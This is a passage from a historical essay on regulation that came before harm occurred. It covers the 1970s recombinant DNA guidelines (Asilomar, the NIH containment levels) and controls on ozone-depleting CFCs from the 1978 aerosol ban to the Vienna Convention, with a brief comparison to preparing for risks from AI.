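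The siting rule would almost certainly have come without SL-1. Before that accident, a draft already existed, the AEC chairman had promised Congress a rule, and the industry wanted guidance. It is much less clear that anyone would have set up Teller's committee in 1947 without Hiroshima. The bomb programme created the reactors, and the law that followed the bomb put them all under one agency, which could send a project to a remote desert without shareholders' approval. Once private companies had to pay for transmission lines, the exclusion distance around a reactor fell from five miles to a quarter of a mile.

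## Genetic engineering guidelines, 1973 to 1976

The biologists who wrote the first rules for genetic engineering worked in university buildings, often with a species of bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so they could not rely on distance to protect the public, as Teller's committee could with reactors. They took most of their safety barriers from laboratories that handled dangerous germs, where people had been catching diseases from their work for generations.

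DNA is the molecule that carries a cell's hereditary instructions, and a gene is a stretch of it that codes for one protein. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts DNA from two kinds of cell with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use to chop up foreign DNA. Some of these enzymes leave ends that stick together, so pieces from different species join when mixed. One piece, the vector, usually comes from a virus or from a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. The researcher puts the joined molecule into a host cell, most often the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and the host copies the foreign gene each time it divides. *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental assessment by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports that biologists had by then moved genes from toads and fruit flies into *E. coli*. NIH paid for most American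 work of this kind.

### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to use the virus to carry them into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz had a related plan, to put SV40's genes into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy them. She described it that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, and one of the teachers, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. As Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, tells it, Pollack pointed out that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells and that *E. coli* grows in the gut. (Donald Fredrickson was director of the NIH when it issued its guidelines.)

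Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", meaning that it would be a disaster if one of the agents researchers were already handling turned out to cause cancer in people. His remark applied to ordinary tumour viruses as much as to recombinant ones. He mentioned the bomb to convey how bad an unforeseen result could be, and no limit or classification in the later rules was based on it.

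Berg at first saw no reason for alarm, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step in the autumn. Mertz had her own doubts. Yi (2025) describes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* how a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had introduced her to arguments about the misuse of genetics, and how she told Berg she would not continue. In October 1971 a colleague in the same laboratory joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species, but nobody there put it into a cell. The next year Mertz found a much easier way to make such molecules, using the enzyme EcoRI, which leaves sticky ends. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had tried putting her molecules into *E. coli*, she answered that she had destroyed them in a steam steriliser.

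Berg then organised a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in January 1973. About 100 scientists came. Berg told them that failing to at least try to define the hazards would be to "play Russian roulette" with their own health and that of people who relied on their judgment. Francis Black of Yale worried that safety measures would use up research money. Even if "five or ten people" lost their lives, he said, that might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save. Yi treats the meeting as a direct result of the recombinant work, although Fredrickson notes that the published proceedings do not mention recombinant experiments. Mertz's plan had prompted the meeting, but the scientists discussed viruses that already existed.

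Five months later Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference on nucleic acids that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. He said that *E. coli* had copied the hybrid. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg.

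The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Baltimore, Zinder and colleagues), a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974 and usually known as the Berg letter. Cohen and Boyer signed it too. The group asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: making plasmids that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to produce toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also asked colleagues to think carefully before linking animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. They asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the deferral as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that researchers universally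 observed it.

The famous international meeting at Asilomar took place from 24 to 27 February 1975, with about 150 scientists and 16 journalists. On the last morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five raised their hands against the organisers' final statement. They included Cohen, who objected that he could not see the wording, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the Berg letter. The next day the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules, and on 23 June 1976 the NIH issued its full guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), these were binding only on NIH-supported researchers until other federal agencies adopted them.

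### Infections in older laboratories

The guidelines preceded harm more clearly than the reactor rules did. In 1976 there was no known case of a recombinant organism hurting anyone, and the NIH assessment called the hazards speculative. Later research has not found any earlier cases that were missed. But the guidelines came before harm only if the regulated activity is defined as making recombinant organisms, because there was already a long record of direct harm from handling microbes in laboratories.

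S. E. Sulkin and Robert Pike had been compiling that record since the 1940s. Their first survey, in 1949, covered 222 viral infections caught in laboratories, 21 of them fatal. For the second, in 1951, they sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories and assembled 1,342 cases, only a third of which had been published. About 3 per cent of the patients had died. The most common disease was brucellosis, a bacterial fever that people normally catch from livestock. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) summarises these surveys and adds that only 16 per cent of the 1951 cases followed a recorded accident. Most of those accidents involved sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth or using a needle and syringe.

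Pike later raised the total to 3,921 cases, with 164 deaths, or about 4 per cent. He attributed 59 per cent of the infections to research and 18 per cent to known accidents, according to Kruse and Barbeito's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*. In the great majority of cases, the victim had most likely breathed in an aerosol, a mist of droplets too fine to notice.

These infections rarely spread beyond the person working with the microbe. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) recorded 109 infections among its staff between 1947 and 1973 and found none among their families or neighbours. The surveys were therefore good evidence that researchers would infect themselves, but they gave little support to the public's later fear of an epidemic starting in a laboratory.

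The biologists at Asilomar made little use of the surveys. In a draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers wrote instead that the new methods had brought them into an area with many unknowns, and "it is this ignorance" that made the utmost caution wise. They did not mention Sulkin or Pike, and they could not have cited the total of 3,921, because Pike did not present it until that October, at a safety conference in Kentucky, eight months after Asilomar.

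Many of the participants came from outside the community that held those safety conferences, which three army installations had begun in 1955. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder, who recalled that most early workers in the field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know how to avoid infection. Fredrickson remembers viruses on open benches and centrifuges surrounded by a mist of bacteria. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked the plasmid panel's members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics. The panel members sheepishly admitted that they had too little.

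During his inquiries in 1971, Berg visited virologists at the NIH in a building known as the Memorial Laboratories, which commemorated scientists who had caught fatal diseases during their research. Neither Fredrickson nor Yi reports that the building itself changed his mind.

Two outbreaks before the Berg letter seem to have mattered less than one might expect. In 1967 laboratory workers in Marburg and Frankfurt, in West Germany, and in Belgrade caught an unknown virus from the tissues of imported monkeys, and seven people died. One patient apparently infected his wife two months after he left hospital. In 1973 a laboratory worker in London caught smallpox, and two visitors to her hospital ward caught it from her and died. Both outbreaks spread beyond the laboratory, but the draft statement from Asilomar mentions neither. Judging by that document, the case for the guidelines did not draw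 on these earlier harms, although smallpox later entered the rules by another route.

### The virus in the polio vaccine

The scientists talked far more about SV40, which had already reached millions of people through polio vaccine. Vaccine makers grew the poliovirus in monkey kidney cells. After researchers isolated SV40 from monkeys in 1960, they found that it had contaminated many of these cell cultures and some lots of vaccine. A survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to SV40 in many of the people vaccinated.

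This initially reassured Berg. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he knew when Pollack called that countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and that early batches of polio vaccine had contained it without apparent harm. Participants at the first Asilomar meeting examined the same evidence and found no sign of a change in the rate or type of cancer among several million vaccine recipients, but they agreed that only a fuller study could settle the matter. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, left the meeting less worried about laboratory viruses causing cancer.

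Others saw the same facts as a reason for caution. In an interview filmed for the Web of Stories archive, one researcher said that there had been no immediate jump in cancer among the Americans who received the virus, but that nobody could rule out a rise 20 years later. His laboratory kept its rooms at lower pressure than the corridor so that air would flow in. After the first Asilomar meeting, Berg had his staff tested. All of them had antibodies to SV40, although none had fallen ill. He began storing blood samples in case cancers appeared later.

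SV40 therefore does not fit neatly into the category of borrowed harm. A huge number of people were accidentally exposed to it with no detectable injury, though the scientists knew that tumours might take decades to appear. The exposure taught them that a virus could spread widely through a medical product before anyone noticed it, but not that SV40 was dangerous.

### How the NIH borrowed its safety levels

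The earlier infections influenced the rules mainly through standards that others had written in response to them. In 1966 Arnold Wedum, the army's leading specialist in laboratory safety, proposed four indicators of how risky a microbe was to handle, the first being the number of laboratory infections it had caused. From 1969 the CDC sorted disease-causing microbes into classes of increasing hazard. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) had its own safety levels for tumour viruses and an office that inspected its contractors' laboratories.

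At Asilomar, the panel on animal viruses recommended using the cancer institute's existing rules for moderate-risk viruses, under which its members thought most recombinant experiments could go ahead. The NIH committee also drew on existing rules, but more systematically. It defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and wrote that they differed in detail but approximated the CDC's classes, the levels proposed at Asilomar and those of the cancer institute. It said it had based its descriptions on existing approaches to hazardous organisms.

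| Level | Main requirements in the 1976 guidelines | CDC class | NCI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on open benches | 1 | None |
| P2 | Limited access, no mouth pipetting, safety cabinets or similar equipment for work that makes much aerosol | 2 | Low |
| P3 | Controlled entry, air flowing inward, open vessels handled only in safety cabinets | 3 | Moderate |
| P4 | Isolated building or area, air locks, showers on leaving, sealed cabinets, treated exhaust air | 4 | High |

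Some clauses closely match the causes of infection in the surveys. The committee discouraged mouth pipetting at P1 and banned it from P2 upwards, and it wanted researchers to avoid hypodermic needles when they had an alternative. The cabinets and inward airflow dealt with aerosols. These measures would have prevented many of the infections that Sulkin and Pike had counted. For shipping recombinant material, the committee applied existing federal rules for packages of disease-causing microbes.

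Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of the second Asilomar meeting, wrote in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) that the equipment was "not new" and that laboratories had developed it for known pathogens. She also explained that the safeguards for an organism nobody had yet made should be at least as strict as those for its most hazardous parent. The committee could not measure the danger of a new hybrid, so it started from the diseases that the donor and the host were known to cause.

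The committee used the same classifications to decide which experiments researchers had to postpone. It barred the use of DNA from organisms in CDC classes 3, 4 and 5, and from tumour viruses that the cancer institute rated as a moderate risk. Class 4 included wild smallpox virus, so the ban on using its DNA rested on a long history of deaths. The committee also deferred work with genes for powerful toxins and the deliberate release of recombinant organisms, which became the central issue in later European disputes over genetically modified food.

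Recombinant DNA research also took over a facility from the older field. Kruse and Barbeito describe a set of sealed cabinets that engineers installed in 1954 at Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological warfare research in Maryland. Researchers used them until 1971 to study anthrax, plague and other highly infectious agents. In January 1977 workers began converting the facility for recombinant DNA research at level P4. The orange biohazard sign that the guidelines required on the doors of P3 and P4 laboratories also first appeared at Fort Detrick, in 1966.

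### Bacteria that could not live outside

The committee had much less to copy for what it called biological containment than for physical safeguards such as air locks and cabinets. Biological containment means choosing or altering the microbe and its vector so that they die, or fail to spread, if they escape.

Most experiments used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which descends from a sample taken from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. After decades in laboratories it seldom settles in a healthy bowel. But Singer pointed out that it stays alive on its way through the gut, and might pass a plasmid to bacteria that live there. The committee graded the protection in three steps:

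- EK1: standard K-12 with suitable existing vectors.
- EK2: a host or vector that researchers had genetically weakened, so that no more than about one in 100 million would keep the inserted gene alive outside special laboratory conditions.
- EK3: an EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals, including humans or other primates, had confirmed.

If someone spilled a billion EK2 bacteria, about ten should survive. Researchers could achieve this with, for example, a strain that needed an unusual nutrient or one that died on contact with intestinal bile salts. The committee gave every permitted experiment both a P level and an EK level, so that each barrier would compensate for failures in the other. By January 1977 the NIH had certified a few EK2 systems and no EK3 systems.

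Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, had argued at Asilomar in 1975 for using research organisms that were unfit for life outside the laboratory. Fredrickson says the idea was not completely new, but Brenner's enthusiasm made people think about how it could reopen blocked research. Specialists in one bacterial virus stayed up that night and had a safer version on paper by morning. Vaccine makers had weakened microbes long before, but they did it to protect the person being vaccinated. Requiring that research organisms be unfit to survive outside the laboratory, and setting a number for how unfit, was an invention, and the committee made it without any accident to learn from.

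The disabled bacteria were also a less effective safeguard than their designers believed. Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that they turned out to be hardier than people had thought. The borrowed measures had been used for decades, so their weaknesses were better known.

### Foresight, routine safety or self-defence

In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asked how novel the risk from recombinant DNA had been, to judge whether Asilomar was a fair precedent for preparing against dangers from AI. The method could produce new organisms in a new mixture, since it could move genes between species that did not normally exchange them. Few natural microbes are extremely dangerous, but nobody could assume that the same would be true of microbes made by a new process. However, people had already dealt with mutant microbes and with species introduced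 from other continents. Grace concluded that the practical problems were much like those of handling microbes already known to be dangerous, and that the risk from recombinant DNA was probably less novel than the risk from AI.

She also found that the scientists had looked only a short way ahead. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her they spent little time on dangers more than five years off, because the experiments already possible kept them busy. The scientists at Asilomar therefore acted early in the sequence of harm but did not plan far into the future.

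Grace's findings support the view that the guidelines were ordinary laboratory safety finally reaching molecular biologists. The rules improved practice whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous, and both Berg and the geneticist George Church named this among the most important results. But Grace goes too far when she writes that laboratories had hardly dealt with similar hazards from natural organisms by 1975. The P levels came from institutions that had dealt with such hazards for years, though many people entering the new field had not learned their methods.

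Admirers emphasise the pause itself. Researchers gave up experiments that could have made their names because of a danger nobody had observed. Mertz, for one, might otherwise have been the first person to clone a gene. Routine safety practice cannot explain their decision to stop. Peterson observes that in most fields a similar discussion would have led to pressure to be careful, not to suggestions of stopping.

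Critics reply that the scientists were protecting their freedom from outsiders. On the third evening of the 1975 meeting, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described the lawsuits that could follow an infection and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". The organisers worked through the night on the statement that the meeting approved the next day. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, had sent a letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part, but the meeting never formally discussed it. The organisers had also left genetic engineering of people and military uses off the programme. Yi adds that Stanford had a commercial interest. It had filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium,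 and Berg knew of the effort.

Fear of legislation cannot explain why Berg put off an experiment that no official had questioned. Pollack called him in 1971, and Fredrickson describes the controversy as still well contained among molecular biologists in 1972. By June 1974, however, Lewis was warning Berg that lawmakers would step in if scientists did not restrain themselves. The threat of regulation probably made the final consensus quicker and narrower, but it also created opposition to the guidelines. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, opposed the detailed recommendations at Asilomar because he expected them to become law.

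### After 1976

The scientists had always meant to start with strict rules and loosen them as they learned more. Singer described this as one of the guidelines' principles, along with a review at least once a year. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts dismissed the idea that K-12 posed a serious risk of turning into a dangerous gut microbe. The NIH made the first substantial relaxation at the end of 1978. Legislators proposed many controls on the research during the 1970s, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine. However, Grace notes that Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. By 2015, she writes, the NIH guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant work.

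Compliance with the guidelines was good but not perfect. Researchers in San Francisco broke them while racing to clone the insulin gene. Yi cites this as a reason to doubt how well the guidelines controlled commercial work.

The relaxation does not prove that the scientists of 1975 had been foolish. As Grace points out, someone can think a disaster improbable but still worth preparing for. It does mean that nobody can point to an illness the rules prevented by restricting recombinant DNA rather than by guarding against ordinary infections. Biologists who now oppose making mirror bacteria face the same difficulty. The physical containment levels outlasted the fears that produced them. By the 1980s the standard American advice on handling infectious microbes used four biosafety levels that, as the National Research Council put it, paralleled P1 to P4. The genetic engineering rules had drawn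 on earlier rules for handling germs, and they later influenced those rules in turn.

In 2025, fifty years after the Asilomar meeting, writers still disagreed over what to celebrate. Yi contrasted the many accounts that applaud the scientists' restraint with others that criticise them for reducing social and ethical questions to technical ones. The editorial *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discussed Asilomar, which individual scientists had organised, alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments had organised. That treaty, which bans such weapons, came into force a month after the meeting. The pairing is a useful corrective because the biologists at Asilomar had set military misuse aside. Baltimore told Grace that worry about recombinant weapons probably drew attention away from natural ones, which he thought were still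 more effective.

### Whether the rules would have come anyway

Some of the guidelines would probably have arrived without Berg's experiment at Stanford, and cancer researchers would most likely have faced tighter containment in the 1970s anyway. By 1970, according to Peterson, tumour viruses were already one of three areas in which the government set mandatory safety standards for research. Lewis was pressing for more. He worked with hybrids of SV40 and adenovirus, a cause of respiratory infections. The hybrids were, in effect, natural recombinants, which had formed by themselves when vaccine researchers grew adenovirus in monkey cells. In 1971 Watson demanded samples for Cold Spring Harbor, and Lewis was reluctant to share them unless the recipients agreed to precautions. He sent them the next month, but kept urging his superiors to require a written understanding with anyone who received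 such viruses, and the NIH eventually adopted precautions of this kind.

The moratorium would have been much less likely without Pollack, Mertz and Berg, as would a requirement to treat *E. coli* carrying apparently harmless mammalian DNA as potentially dangerous. No outbreak forced either step, and Berg himself had read the vaccine evidence as a reason for less concern.

The pause could still have happened without the earlier infections, since the scientists justified it by what they did not know. But the NIH committee was able to adopt working rules the day after the conference because other people had already tested the cabinets, classified the microbes and trained some of the staff, after thousands of infections. Without that experience, the biologists would have had to choose between a longer moratorium and untested safeguards.

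## Controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, 1971 to 1990

Factories had been making ozone-depleting chemicals for about forty years when scientists first suspected them of harm, whereas biologists could pause their experiments before anyone had made the organisms they feared. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronic parts. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the treaty that now controls CFCs, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that they had passed all the usual industrial safety tests, and that nobody had considered what they might do 30 miles up.

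Governments acted on ozone depletion in several separate decisions, which popular accounts often merge into a single response to the "ozone hole" over Antarctica. In 1978 American regulators banned most spray cans that used CFCs. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, an agreement to cooperate on research. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut production, and in London in 1990 they turned the cuts into a complete phase-out. The table lists these decisions alongside the main scientific findings.

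| Date | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predict that CFCs will destroy ozone | |
| September 1976 | The US National Academy of Sciences supports the prediction | |
| March 1978 | | US agencies ban most CFC aerosols |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | British scientists report severe ozone loss over Antarctica | |
| September 1987 | | Montreal Protocol |
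| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel blames CFCs and related chemicals for the hole, and finds losses in the north | |
| 1990 | | London amendments |

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Sunlight creates it in the stratosphere, a layer of air that starts 10 to 15 kilometres up in most places, and other reactions constantly break it down. CFCs upset this balance. Ozone makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, but it absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B light, which damages living cells.

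1. CFC molecules react with almost nothing near the ground and don't wash out in rain, so air currents slowly carry them into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

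Together, the last two reactions turn an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again. Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays* puts the number of ozone molecules destroyed by each chlorine atom at about 10,000. Some CFCs last for more than a century, so if a government waited until it could measure the damage, the air would already hold enough CFCs to continue it for decades.

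Doctors knew that sunlight causes skin cancer long before anyone worried about CFCs. The disease is more common in fair-skinned people and, among them, in sunnier places. Ultraviolet-B damages the DNA in skin cells, and a cell that repairs the damage wrongly can begin to multiply out of control. Less ozone overhead lets more ultraviolet-B reach the ground, so an hour outdoors does more damage. Researchers could therefore estimate how many extra cancers ozone loss would cause by comparing places that already received different amounts of ultraviolet light.

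Those estimates used borrowed harm, if going out in the sun counts as an activity. The skin cancer patients in the data had fallen ill under an intact ozone layer. Their cancers gave people in the ozone debate a way to judge the effect of an exposure that nobody had yet received, as X-ray burns and radium poisoning had done for Teller's reactor committee.

### The dispute over supersonic airliners

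The idea that a new technology might thin the ozone layer entered American politics before anyone suspected CFCs. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, an article in the Natural Resources Journal, traces it to the early 1970s debate over supersonic transports, airliners that would fly faster than sound and release their exhaust in the stratosphere. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen warned in 1970 that nitrogen compounds from human activities could reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone. In March 1971 James McDonald, a physicist at the University of Arizona, told a congressional committee that a fleet of these aircraft would cause thousands of additional skin cancers a year in the United States. Congress stopped funding the American version that month, though mainly because of its cost and noise.

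Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu* calls this the most successful of the early ozone campaigns. It is a critical history from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes much environmental regulation. The campaign succeeded in that the aircraft was never built, but that is weak evidence of how much the ozone argument contributed.

The large fleet of high-altitude aircraft never flew, so the dispute produced no injuries that campaigners could cite in support of later controls. It did give them an argument they could apply to other products, that exhaust could damage ozone and so cause skin cancer. It also led the Department of Transportation to pay for a study of high-altitude flight, which reported in 1974 that the effects on ozone might be serious and needed further investigation, according to Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary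 Principle*.

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan were studying emissions from NASA's rockets when they concluded that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. They knew of no large source of chlorine at that height. The next year Molina and Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, studied what happened to CFCs in the atmosphere and found that they were such a source.

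### The American aerosol ban

Molina and Rowland published their prediction in June 1974 and called that December for a ban on CFCs in hairspray, deodorants and pesticides. Aerosols were the obvious place to start because they were then the largest use of CFCs and people could easily do without them. *Aerosol Sprays* reports the two chemists' estimate that continued releases would destroy between 7 and 13 per cent of the ozone layer in 15 years. They based it almost entirely on laboratory experiments and computer projections, and nobody had detected any loss of ozone.

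American agencies waited for a second opinion, which came from the National Academy of Sciences in September 1976. Russell Train, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said in *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (Train, 1976) that the Academy had confirmed that CFCs deplete ozone, that this lets in more ultraviolet light, and that skin cancer would increase as a result. Alexander Schmidt, the head of the FDA, called the matter "a simple case of negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". The FDA also projected the number of additional cases of different skin cancers in *Fluorocarbons EIS*, its environmental impact statement for the proposed rule.

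The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, published a rule in August 1977 requiring a warning on CFC sprays under its authority. In March 1978 it joined the EPA and the FDA in ordering a phase-out of "non-essential" uses. In 1976, the year Morris gives for the ban, the agencies had only proposed it. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978 and stop filling cans with them on 15 December, and could not ship old stock between states after 15 April 1979. The agencies exempted some inhaled medicines, aircraft maintenance products and insecticides, among others.

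#### Vinyl chloride and other chemical scares

The CFC ban followed an alarm about vinyl chloride, a gas that is used to make the plastic PVC and that some manufacturers also used as a propellant in spray cans. In January 1974 B.F. Goodrich disclosed that workers at its plastics factory in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. Resources for the Future's *Toxic Chemicals* reports at least fifteen deaths among former PVC workers and further cases among people who lived near the plants. By the end of 1974 the FDA, the EPA and the CPSC had moved to take the gas out of household sprays, cosmetics and pesticides.

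The removal of vinyl chloride from sprays was based on evidence of harm to a different group, since the known victims had worked in or lived near factories and the rule protected people using hairspray. Four years later, the same three agencies removed CFCs from the same cans, but officials justified that ban without mentioning vinyl chloride. When the CPSC granted a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, it gave the destruction of the ozone layer as the only source of the risk. Train also explained the ban by linking ozone loss to skin cancer and other effects of ultraviolet light.

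Aerosols had critics before they were linked to ozone loss. A newspaper report of June 1975, kept in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, describes several petitions before the commission, some of which it had been studying for as long as two years. The earliest therefore dated from about a year before Molina and Rowland's paper. One group wanted a health warning on all aerosols, because Americans bought three billion cans a year and were breathing in fine droplets from them, especially in small rooms such as bathrooms. The commission was thus already considering complaints about spray cans when it received the ozone petition. This may have made officials and shoppers more receptive to concerns about ozone, but the timing is weaker evidence of that than a statement by an official would be.

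The influence of other poisons on the law is easier to show. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, a mid-1970s article, discusses CFCs alongside vinyl chloride, the pesticide DDT, the germ killer hexachlorophene and diethylstilbestrol, a drug doctors gave to prevent miscarriage, which caused cancer in some of the children. It links these crises to the rapid growth of the synthetic chemicals industry, whose output rose from 7 million tons in 1950 to 63 million in 1970. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976. According to EPA's *Train Sees New Toxic Substances Law as "Preventive Medicine"*, Train presented the Act as a way to deal with CFCs and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial oils that had been a problem for years. The EPA then used the Act for its part of the aerosol ban.

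The CFC debate is hard to separate from debates about other chemicals. Russell Peterson, who spent 26 years as a chemist at DuPont before becoming a government adviser, said, "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty." Morris quotes this as part of the case for the CFC ban, but Benedick recalls that Peterson was talking about other potentially harmful chemicals. If Benedick is right, people had formed the principle in response to known poisons and then applied it to a gas that was harmless to breathe in ordinary use.

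#### What the four tests show about the ban

Judged by the order of events, the aerosol ban has a strong claim to be anticipatory. The agencies acted after Molina and Rowland's prediction and ten years before anyone proved that the ozone layer was thinning. The Ozone Trends Panel's later comparison of measurements from 1969 and 1986 weakens this claim slightly, because some loss may already have been under way in 1978, too small for anyone to see. The severe spring losses over Antarctica sped up from 1979.

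The officials based their statements on a forecast and on skin cancer from ordinary sunlight, a harm the chemicals had not caused. Their legal powers came from statutes that Congress had written for poisonous or dangerous products. The FDA, for example, acted under the drug and cosmetics law that began with the 1938 act. But the rule's central idea, to stop the trivial uses and leave the others for later, did not come from an earlier accident.

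The counterfactual test suggests that much of the change would have happened anyway. CFC releases from aerosols fell about 40 per cent before the ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Consumers were boycotting the sprays, and some companies gave up CFCs early. SC Johnson's *CFCs Out of Aerosol*, the company's own flattering account, describes its decision to drop them in 1975 and says that propane and isobutane turned out to be among the cheapest gases available. The vinyl chloride scare was probably unnecessary, because switching was cheap and the prediction about ozone was frightening enough on its own.

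The agencies found it much harder to control other uses of CFCs. In October 1978 the EPA expected to decide within about a year whether to control CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and other products. But the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) has no entry between the aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol nine years later.

### The Vienna Convention of March 1985

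International discussion began at about the same time as the American rule-making. In 1977 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan of action on the ozone layer and set up a committee to coordinate research. In 1981 it appointed a working group to draft a treaty. Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP, argued in 1982 that if later observations proved the theory right, future generations would inherit the extra ultraviolet light.

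The obstacle was Europe, where several large CFC producers had factories. The European Community had agreed on a voluntary limit in 1979 but opposed a binding one. According to Benedick, industry and government were so close that during the later talks his delegation came across an official Community instruction typed on a French chemical company's letterhead.

The Vienna Convention was therefore a weak agreement. Twenty nations signed it in March 1985. Its text spoke of a "potentially harmful impact" from changes to the ozone layer and committed governments to research, monitoring and cooperation. It contained no limits on CFCs, which disappointed many people, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* records. (The IISD is the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian research organisation.)

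The Vienna Convention was signed in March 1985, two months before the British paper announcing the discovery of the ozone hole came out. Some accounts, including AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), nevertheless list the convention among the results of that discovery. The mistake is understandable, since the two events were close together and the later Montreal Protocol is legally an addition to the convention.

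By the sequence test, the Vienna Convention came after the damage had begun but before anyone had publicly identified it. Its conditional language fits the state of knowledge at the time, and its clauses on research and monitoring suited governments that couldn't agree on whether there was a problem. Drafting had started four years before the discovery, so the convention would have come without it. If the British paper had appeared in January, governments might have faced more pressure to agree to limits in March, but the cause of the losses was still in dispute two years later.

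### Damage that nobody had recognised

Several groups had evidence of the ozone hole before the diplomats met in Vienna. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had been studying measurements from Halley Station in Antarctica. In October 1983, during the southern spring, the ozone reading there fell below 200 Dobson units for the first time (100 units would form a layer of ozone one millimetre thick at ground level). Their paper reported that spring levels had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. According to an interview with Shanklin cited by a reader of RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, the work began when the survey was preparing for a public open day and people were worried about exhaust from Concorde. That worry helped to uncover the ozone loss, although supersonic aircraft had not caused it.

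Benedick tells the well-known story that American satellites missed the hole because their computers automatically rejected readings too low to fit the models. RealClimate shows that this is only partly true. The software marked any value below 180 units as doubtful but did not delete it. In 1984, while processing the data for October 1983, NASA staff noticed many marked readings and checked them against the instrument at the South Pole. Its operators had read the wrong channels, so it wrongly gave a normal value of about 300. By December 1984 the NASA team trusted its results enough to submit a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman's paper appeared first.

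Other warnings also went unheeded. In 1984 the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station, and some listeners told him to check his calibration. The British group had written to NASA in October 1983, but this did not lead to a comparison of the two sets of data. Farman later complained about the "huge gulf" between people who wrote papers and people who made the observations.

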